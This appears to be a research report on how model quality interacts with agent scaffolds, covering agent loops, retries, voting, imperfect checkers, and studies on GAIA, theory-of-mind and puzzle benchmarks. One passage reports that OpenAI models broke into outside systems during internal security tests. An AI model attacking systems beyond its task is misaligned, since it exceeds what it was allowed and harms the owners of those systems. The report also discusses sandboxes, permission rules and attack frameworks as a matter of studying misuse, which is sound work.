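# How better language models change the gains from scaffolding and the options for misuse

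## What are a model, a scaffold and a system, and when does one multiply the other?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and code, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents and write programs. Products that use a model for longer tasks, such as coding assistants, add ordinary software around it. This software, known as a scaffold or harness, runs the model many times, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and records the results. The same model can succeed at a task in one scaffold and fail in another, so anyone who wants to know what AI can do, or what a criminal could do with it, has to look at the model and scaffold together.

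A better model might make a good scaffold more valuable, because the model can use its tools, or less valuable, because the model no longer needs the scaffold.

### The model alone and the agent's loop

A model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a short piece of text, and produces new tokens until its answer ends. This process is called inference, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI hosting company Hugging Face, states that a model "answers one prompt and stops". A model can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program.

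An agent is a model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix a program that averages a list of temperatures but fails one of its tests. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools (open a file, change a file, run the tests) and her request. The model outputs a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool, in this case the one that runs the tests. The scaffold runs the tests, which show that the program divides by zero when the list is empty. It appends this result, called the observation, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model's next three outputs are, in turn, calls to open the file, to change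 the faulty line so that it first checks for an empty list, and to run the tests again. This time they all pass. The model's fifth output is an ordinary message describing the repair. Because it contains no tool call, the scaffold stops.

In those five calls, the model made every choice and the scaffold carried out every action on the programmer's machine. By the third call, the model's only record of the failed test was the copy in its prompt. The tests served as a checker, which is anything a system can use to determine whether an attempt worked. Without a checker, the loop would still have ended at the first message with no tool call, whether or not the program ran.

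An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during a long job, and the history of those calls can outgrow the model's context window, which is the most tokens the model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set length, OpenAI's scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The model then loses whatever the shorter version omits, unless the scaffold has stored it elsewhere.

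### What a scaffold contains

The meanings of "scaffold" and "harness" vary. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that the two can't be separated in practice, because the software keeps rebuilding the instructions as it runs, and uses one term for the whole layer. In this report, "scaffold" means that whole layer.

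Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web or editing a file. Memory keeps notes outside the context window and puts them back into the prompt when they are relevant. A planning component has the model break the task into steps and stores the list separately from the conversation. Retry rules repeat a step that failed. A selection rule chooses among several complete attempts, for example by running tests, taking a majority vote or asking another model to judge. In larger scaffolds, one agent assigns subtasks to others, each with its own prompt and loop.

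Other parts restrict what the model can do. Gertler and colleagues identify eight components, including the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's code can reach, and the permission rules, which determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking a person. Either can fail while the other works, because a process in an intact sandbox can still delete the wrong files, and strict permission rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. Whoever writes the scaffold decides on both, so someone with harmful aims can leave them out.

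The system is the model plus its scaffold, tools, inference budget and any human operator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines models with other components. A system-level gain is an improvement that comes from the scaffold, the tools or the budget while the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "inference-time enhancements" for techniques that improve performance after the initial training "without changing the underlying model".

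Strictly, a base model is what developers have after the first and largest stage of training, before the fine-tuning that makes it a usable assistant. Writers on agents use the term more loosely, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) does when it describes how a harness "turns a base model into an agent". They usually mean the finished model, with all the training its developer gave it. This report uses "model" and "underlying model" in the same sense, so training a published model further creates a new model and does not change the scaffold. The effects of model and scaffold can still be hard to separate because developers now train models inside particular scaffolds, as Gertler and colleagues note. A model may score well partly because it is tested in a scaffold similar to the one it was trained in.

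The inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of money, that a system may use on one task. Raising it is the simplest way to get a system-level gain, because the system can just try the task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, ten attempts give 65%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this measure pass@k. It counts a task as solved if any attempt works, but a real system benefits only if a checker can identify the successful attempt. Assuming independence may also overstate the gain. A model with a 10% average may always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts solve no more tasks than one.

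Budget and scaffold often change together, which makes it hard to tell where a gain came from. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model was asked twice to build the same computer game. Working as a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller scaffold with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. Because the second run also cost about twenty times as much, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the scaffold's design.

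### Complements, substitutes and the choice of scale

In economics, two inputs are complements if more of one raises the gain from the other, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. A model and a scaffold are therefore complements if a better model gains more from the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard of agents, consider both possibilities. Models and scaffolds may turn out to be substitutes if future models no longer need elaborate scaffolds, perhaps because they build their own tools as they go. The researchers think this is less likely and suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, though they say they cannot show this with their data.

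Part of the difficulty is that the answer can depend on the arithmetic. In this invented example, one scaffold helps a weak model and a strong one:

| | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| Strong model | 50% | 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 0.85 |

In percentage points, the strong model gains twice as much from the scaffold as the weak model does, so model and scaffold look like complements. As a ratio, the weak model gains more, so model and scaffold look like substitutes. In log-odds, the two gains are almost equal.

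The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When the scaffold raises the weak model's success rate from 10% to 20%, its odds rise from 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and its log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.39, a gain of 0.81. When the strong model goes from 50% to 70%, its odds rise from 1 to 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and its log-odds rise from 0 to 0.85. The scaffold therefore multiplies the weak model's odds by 2.25 and the strong model's by 2.33.

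A scaffold can most usefully be said to multiply a model's odds of success, because the odds can keep multiplying even when the success rate is above 50% and has no room to double. Multiplying the strong model's odds by exactly 2.25, the weak model's factor, would raise its success rate from 50% to 69%, which accounts for 19 of the 20 points it gained. The same factor would raise a model from 95% to just under 98%. Measured in points, the scaffold would seem to have lost most of its value, although its effect on the odds would be the same.

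The choice of scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit counts of outcomes, such as how many break-ins a new tool would add. Over a thousand tasks, the scaffold adds 100 successes for the weak model and 200 for the strong one. Ratios suit questions of cost. If every attempt costs the same, the scaffold cuts the average number of attempts per success from ten to five for the weak model, but only from 2 to 1.4 for the strong one. Log-odds suit the question of whether the scaffold itself works better with one model than with another, regardless of where each started. Gundlach and colleagues use log-odds because scores cannot exceed 100%, and a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger improvement in ability than a one-point step near the middle. In log-odds, the step from 94% to 95% is worth 0.19, and the step from 50% to 51% is worth 0.04.

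There is some evidence that log-odds describe real systems better than percentages do, though it counts more clearly against adding percentages than in favour of log-odds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. The analysis sets the log-odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. It splits ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pair, and any complementarity would show up in the pair's part. Bulut then predicted the success rates of 36 runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in the other data but never together. The predictions missed by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for a rule that adds plain percentage rates. This comparison slightly favours log-odds, because that method also pulls uncertain estimates towards the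 average and the plain rule does not. Taking the mean of the same model's other runs did just as well, with a miss of 7.2 points.

Log-odds are also unreliable when success rates are near zero. A model that solves no tasks has no finite log-odds, and going from one task solved in 500 to two adds 0.70, nearly as much as the scaffold adds in the table. On very hard tests, where weak models solve almost nothing, a single lucky run can look like a large scaffold effect.

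If a scaffold helps one model and harms another, model and scaffold interact on all of these measures. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

### Why misuse belongs to the system

The harm a person can do with a model depends on the whole system it is part of. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may ask its reader to open an attachment before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm comes from the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, for instance in the filters that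 scan incoming mail. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A model that lacks a dangerous skill limits every system built on it, which is a good reason to work on models. But that does not mean a test of the model alone can show how much harm a system could do. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) likewise argues that current practice makes "the model secure, not the system safe".

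A model's conduct in conversation is also a poor guide to how an agent built on it will act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the common assumption that a model's answers reveal the agent's behaviour as strong and unsubstantiated, since an agent receives far longer and more complex inputs. After its models broke into outside systems during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of their tendency to attack systems outside the task. It reported that, under its production scaffold and instructions, the measured tendency could fall to less than a hundredth of its level in the research set-up. Gertler and colleagues cite this figure but caution that it is the developer's own and applies only to that evaluation.

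People can build a system around a model they didn't train. OpenAI's coding scaffold, as Bolin describes it, works with any service that offers the same interface, and some other agents accept any model. The same is true of attack frameworks, which are scaffolds built or adapted for breaking into computer systems. A developer that runs its own model as a service can watch for abuse and close accounts. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter it.

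Tests before release therefore have to allow for scaffolds that the developer did not write and may never see. Trying to get a model's best performance in testing is called elicitation. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, argues that testers should push a model to its limits with their own scaffolds, because users will try to do the same after release. If testers do little elicitation, a low score may just as easily come from a weak scaffold or a small budget as from a weak model.

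## How can a small gain in the model become a large gain in the system?

An agent working through a long task has many chances to make a mistake. If any single mistake ruins the result, a model that errs slightly less often per step will finish far more tasks, and a scaffold that catches mistakes can increase that number further. The scaffold's benefit to a weak model and to a strong one depends on how long the task is and how well the scaffold detects mistakes.

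### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and no mistake can be undone. The agent then finishes the task with probability p^n. At 50 steps, a model with p = 0.95 succeeds 7.7% of the time and a model with p = 0.98 succeeds 36% of the time, so a gain of three percentage points per step raises the success rate on the whole task by almost 29 points.

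A small percentage rise in p raises the success rate by about n times that percentage, because the improvement applies at every step. On a ten-step task, a 1% rise in p raises the success rate by about 10%. Compounding has a larger effect on longer tasks, so at 50 steps the same 1% rise multiplies the success rate by 1.01^50, a gain of 64%.

Setting p^n equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

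n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

This comes to 13.5 steps at p = 0.95, 34 at 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When p is close to 1, the formula is nearly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the failure rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and concludes that tests made of short questions can hide progress. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point on such a test but can complete tasks ten times as long.

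### One retry per step

If a scaffold with a perfect checker lets the agent retry each failed step once, step accuracy goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)^2, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The weaker model's step accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.9975 and the stronger model's from 0.98 to 0.9996.

| Steps in the task | Weaker model, without and with retry | Gain in points | Stronger model, without and with retry | Gain in points |
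|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% → 97.5% | 38 | 81.7% → 99.6% | 18 |
| 50 | 7.7% → 88.2% | 81 | 36.4% → 98.0% | 62 |
| 200 | 0.0% → 60.6% | 61 | 1.8% → 92.3% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% → 8.2% | 8 | 0.0% → 67.0% | 67 |

The rows of the table use the same models and scaffold and differ only in the length of the task. At 50 steps, the weaker model gains more from the retry, so model and scaffold are substitutes. At 1,000 steps, the stronger model gains eight times as much as the weaker one, so they are complements. The switch happens at about 87 steps.

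The retry squares the per-step failure rate, which divides it by 20 for the weaker model (from 5% to 0.25%) and by 50 for the stronger one (from 2% to 0.04%). The task length that the weaker model completes half the time therefore grows from 13.5 steps to 277, and the stronger model's grows from 34 to about 1,730. By this measure the better model always gains more. Short tasks hide the difference because the stronger model has less room to improve. At 50 steps it could gain at most 64 percentage points, and the retry adds 62. A scaffold can thus look less and less useful as models improve if the benchmark uses short tasks, and more useful if it uses long ones. The weaker model gains more at 50 steps when gains are measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the two gains are almost equal.

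These gains also depend on checking every step. If the checker tests only the finished product and the agent has to repeat the whole 50-step task, one retry raises the weaker model's success rate from 7.7% to 15% and the stronger one's from 36% to 60%. Checking each step also takes far less work, since the weaker model averages only 1.05 attempts per step.

A poor checker can also change which model gains more from retries. Suppose the checker passes every correct step but also half of the wrong ones. At 50 steps, one retry per step then adds 19 points to the weaker model's success rate and 23 to the stronger model's, whereas with a perfect checker the weaker model gained more. The retry roughly halves the per-step failure rate for both models, and the stronger model's success rate no longer gets close enough to 100% to limit its gain.

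The chain describes a real job better when mistakes can't be undone. A coding agent that sees a failed test can repair the fault several steps later, so p^n is too pessimistic. An agent that has sent a wrong email or deleted the only copy of a file can't undo the mistake, however good its checker. Many tasks, including attacks on computer networks, mix the two kinds of step. Testers simulate one such attack in 32 steps.

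### Does the error rate stay the same?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate on a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best of these open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would produce that drop only if step accuracy were about 95.5% or lower. Since the model was nearly perfect at the start, its errors must have become more frequent as the task went on.

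To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but they were still vulnerable to errors in the history. One error made the next more likely, so the assumption of independence also fails.

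Changing either the model or the scaffold reduced the problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For a model that answered directly, the researchers reduced the problem by showing it only its most recent turns, which works here because the running total makes older turns unnecessary. The two remedies are substitutes in this case, because a model that already ignores its old mistakes gains less from a scaffold that hides them.

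The evidence from outside this artificial task is less precise. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern of errors causing more errors.

They also compared leading models of 2025 by the longest list of numbers each could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900, which are step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. The two models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could handle lists five times as long.

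Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. His data came from the research organisation METR, which had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close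 enough to the predicted 32% given the noise in the data, though he had not tested the fit formally.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. The analysis fits a curve whose shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate falls. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

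The change matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. With a shape of 0.6, doubling a task's length lowers success from 50% to 35%, a smaller drop than the constant rate predicts. But the task length an agent completes 99% of the time falls from about 1/70 to about 1/1,200 of the length it completes half the time. For an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, the 99% length falls from about nine minutes to half a minute. Ord calls these 99% lengths deeply uncertain, because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a figure twenty times as long.

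Even the claim that failure rates fall during a task goes beyond the data. If half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance, success averages 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks. A single constant rate would give 25% on the two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall, although it never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, in general, curves of success against task length cannot show that failure rates decline within a task, and are compatible even with rates that rise.

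Zhao then measured errors step by step, using a chain of small calculations with a known answer at each stage. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in 573 of 800. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. These are two fairly small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents doing real work. Still, measuring p on short tasks and raising it to the power n may overestimate success on long ones.

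Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and the error rate fell back to that of a short task. A scaffold that splits a long job can get the same benefit, as long as something confirms each intermediate result before the next part begins.

### When does voting help?

Without a checker, a scaffold can ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is right with probability p. The majority of three independent answers is then right with probability 3p^2 − 2p^3, which raises an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.648 but lowers 0.4 to 0.352. Voting favours whichever answer the model gives more often, so here it helps only when p is above 0.5. If the wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, voting can help at a lower p, as long as no single wrong answer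 is more common than the right one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone failed almost every time with more than about six disks.

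Their scaffold makes a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the position that results. The scaffold repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

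and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle, with a target of a 95% chance of no errors at all.

| Accuracy on a single step | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

Above the threshold, a weaker model can match a stronger one's reliability by making more calls. A model that is right 90% of the time needs a little over three times as many answers as one that is right 99.9% of the time. The number of answers needed rises steeply near the threshold, and below it no number is enough. A modest improvement from 50% to 60% therefore makes a previously useless scaffold work, though it still needs a great many answers. Longer tasks need only slightly more answers per step,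 because the required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and accepted each answer once it led by three votes. The system made every move correctly. In this test, a good scaffold was more useful than a stronger model. The researchers estimated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for the same result.

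The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the researchers took steps to make them so. When they tested 10,000 random positions twice, no position produced an error both times. During the full run, the scaffold also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. On a task with more such steps, the vote could settle on a wrong answer.

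The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move is a separate small problem, and a short conventional program could solve the whole thing. The experiment shows that a scaffold can make a model carry out a known plan extremely reliably. Meyerson and colleagues mostly leave the separate problems of finding the plan and working out how to divide an unfamiliar job into steps to future work.

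Voting helped much less in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues took a vote among answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on each turn. They used as many answers as the model could produce with the computation needed to write out its reasoning once. Accuracy improved only slightly, and far less than when the model reasoned before answering. The prompts may explain the difference from the Hanoi result. Each Hanoi call began from a short, clean description of the current position, whereas the answers in the running-total task all followed the same history, including any mistakes in it. Those mistakes could lead most of the answers to the same error, which the vote would then select.

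### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers are imperfect but better than no checker. For example, a checker might accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a model with p = 0.5 produces 100 answers, the checker accepts the 50 right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so 91% of accepted answers are right. If p = 0.1, it accepts 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so only 53% of accepted answers are right.

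Further retries make the system more likely to end up with an accepted answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. The weaker model is therefore right at most 53% of the time at any budget, and a model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt will beat it without any scaffold. The checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten for both models, and the weaker model has a lower ceiling only because it starts with lower odds.

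Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones if given enough attempts. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add a much more thorough hidden set of tests to those in the original benchmarks. They used the original tests as the checker and the full set to determine whether a solution was actually correct. For most models, they collected at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval+ problem and at least 50 to each MBPP+ problem.

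Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, solutions that passed were less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match that attempt's accuracy. A checker that passes the same share of every model's wrong answers would produce the same pattern, because weak models produce more wrong answers. The pattern therefore doesn't have to mean that weak models make subtler mistakes.

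More attempts could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a benefit of 1 and tried various penalties for a wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. At higher penalties, the best number could be zero, meaning that the model was not worth using. More attempts can do harm because the first few solve the easy problems. Later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

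The exact numbers come from 2024 models tested on two sets of small exercises. They also varied a good deal, and many more attempts were worthwhile with some model families when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues also used tests written by people, which a working agent often lacks. If the model has to write its own tests, they expect the gap between weak and strong models could widen, since a weaker model may write worse tests as well as worse programs. The ceiling disappears only when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with software that verifies formal proofs. A weak model can then keep trying for as long as someone pays for the attempts, and with enough attempts it will solve any problem on which its chance of success is above zero.

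## Do stronger models gain more from the same scaffold?

In experiments that change only the model, stronger models have sometimes gained more from the same scaffold and sometimes less. Calculation alone also allows either result. A strong model tends to gain more when weaker ones can't use the scaffold properly or are far from solving the task, and less when it already succeeds most of the time. Some models also suit a particular scaffold better than others, for reasons that have little to do with strength.

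In the earliest results, strong models gained more because both scaffolds tested depended on a skill that weaker models lacked. Chain-of-thought prompting, one of the simplest scaffolds, puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. In 2023 Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), a scaffold that has a model improve a program that improves other programs, and then runs that program on its own code. The program got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model.

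### Three scaffolds with five models

Leading models can now all write out their reasoning and call tools, but it is unclear whether scaffolds help more as models improve beyond that minimum. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA's questions require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and a program checks each answer.

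The first scaffold is an ordinary agent loop. The second, planner-actor-rater, uses three prompts in turn to have the model write a plan, carry it out with tools, and judge the answer, either accepting it or asking for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a single plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model fills every role.

Before collecting the data, Starace published his predictions, including that the most capable models would have smaller scaffold gaps, meaning smaller differences between their best and worst scores across the three scaffolds. He planned for each model to attempt each of 139 questions three times with each scaffold. Of these 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table gives the results for the 86 harder questions.

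| Model | Ordinary loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap in points | Gap if lost attempts count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

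On the 53 easier questions, the prediction held among Anthropic's models: the gap was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap in the experiment, 28 points. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, and Starace concluded that they did not shrink as models became more capable. Small gaps are weak evidence that scaffolds differ, because the highest score minus the lowest is positive by chance alone. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed reliably.

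The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one treats 314 lost attempts. Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the client software could not read, and these attempts ended without an answer. All of them came from Anthropic's models in the two scaffolds with planners. Counting them as wrong gives a gap of 14 points. Dropping them gives 28, but that treats them as a random sample, which they probably weren't, because the error arose after the software had cut earlier web addresses out of a long history and so probably hit longer and harder attempts more often. If Opus would have answered half of its lost planner-actor-rater attempts correctly, the gap would be about 22 points.

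Whether stronger models gain more also depends on how lost attempts are counted. When they were dropped, planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of success over all questions by 3.3. That gain was reliably larger than those of Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.5, but no larger than Sonnet's. When lost attempts were counted as wrong, Opus's odds rose by a factor of 1.5, and no other model's gain was reliably different.

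A second problem is that the ordinary loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The 28-point gap between the ordinary loop and planner-actor-rater therefore reflects both tools and structure. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools. On the harder questions, with the lost attempts dropped, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. In this comparison, the choice of scaffold matters less as Anthropic's models get stronger, as Starace had originally predicted. The pattern does not carry over to other providers, since Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater.

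Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The original plan had it on, but pilot runs showed that its cost was hard to predict. Turning it off may have made the planners look more useful, because a model that reasons at length before acting already does some of its own planning. Similarly, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 no longer needed a scaffold to hide their earlier mistakes.

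### Headroom

Weaker models often gain more from a scaffold, and much of the reason is their headroom, the share of tasks they still fail. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied headroom in *AI4AI at Test-Time* by having a strong model, the builder, write a scaffold for a weaker one, the target. They took questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. The builder received 195 sample questions with answers and could write prompts, rules or ordinary code. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 test questions.

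GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the target in 57 of the 72 runs. It scored 48.8% without a scaffold and averaged 76.3% with one, a gain of 27.5 points, and it improved in every run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% without one. The scaffolds raised its score by 11.0 points, while the same builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 26.2 points. Most of that difference comes from Gemini having fewer errors to fix, since the scaffolds removed 46% of its errors and 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The results on BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, support this explanation. Both models started at about 50% on it, and they gained 42 and 39 points.

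On the other three benchmarks, Gemini started much higher and gained little. Across five builders and four benchmarks, it scored lower with the scaffold than without it in 9 of 20 cases, whereas GPT-5.4-mini never did. Extra prompts and rules can make a model get answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and a strong model has more right answers to begin with.

Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between headroom and gain. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both are calculated from the unscaffolded score. If a scaffold brought every model to the same final score, the correlation would be perfect. Some of these scaffolds came close to equalizing the scores, because they answered many questions with code, without calling the target model. On BigToM, code and fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions on average. In one run they answered nearly every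 question on all four benchmarks and scored 87.9%, so the target model contributed almost nothing to that score.

The builder wrote a new scaffold for each target, so this was not a test of one fixed scaffold. It does show that a better model can also make scaffolding more valuable by writing better scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose to 68.1% with scaffolds it wrote itself and to 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. With scaffolds written by Claude Opus 4.7, it rose to 71.1% when Opus reasoned briefly and to 85.6% when Opus reasoned at length. A strong model may gain little from a scaffold and still be much better at writing one for a weaker model.

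The choice of scale also matters because of headroom. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. One agent had a general scaffold with nothing specific to these games. Another had a specialised scaffold that filed observations by level and attempt, required a written description of how the game worked and used a script to restart lost games. The specialised scaffold gave the model no additional rules or solutions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the levels completed with the number of actions used.

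| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Gain in points | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 26 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 21 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8 | 79% |

The specialised scaffold added about three times as many points to the weakest configuration's score as to the strongest's. However, the strongest configuration gained more than twice as large a share of the points it had been missing.

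The runs had unequal inference budgets. With tokens weighted roughly by price, the specialised scaffold cost 6.8 times as much as the general one in the weakest configuration and 1.7 times as much in the strongest. Extra inference may therefore explain part of the gain, though this is less likely in the strongest configuration.

### Task difficulty and structure

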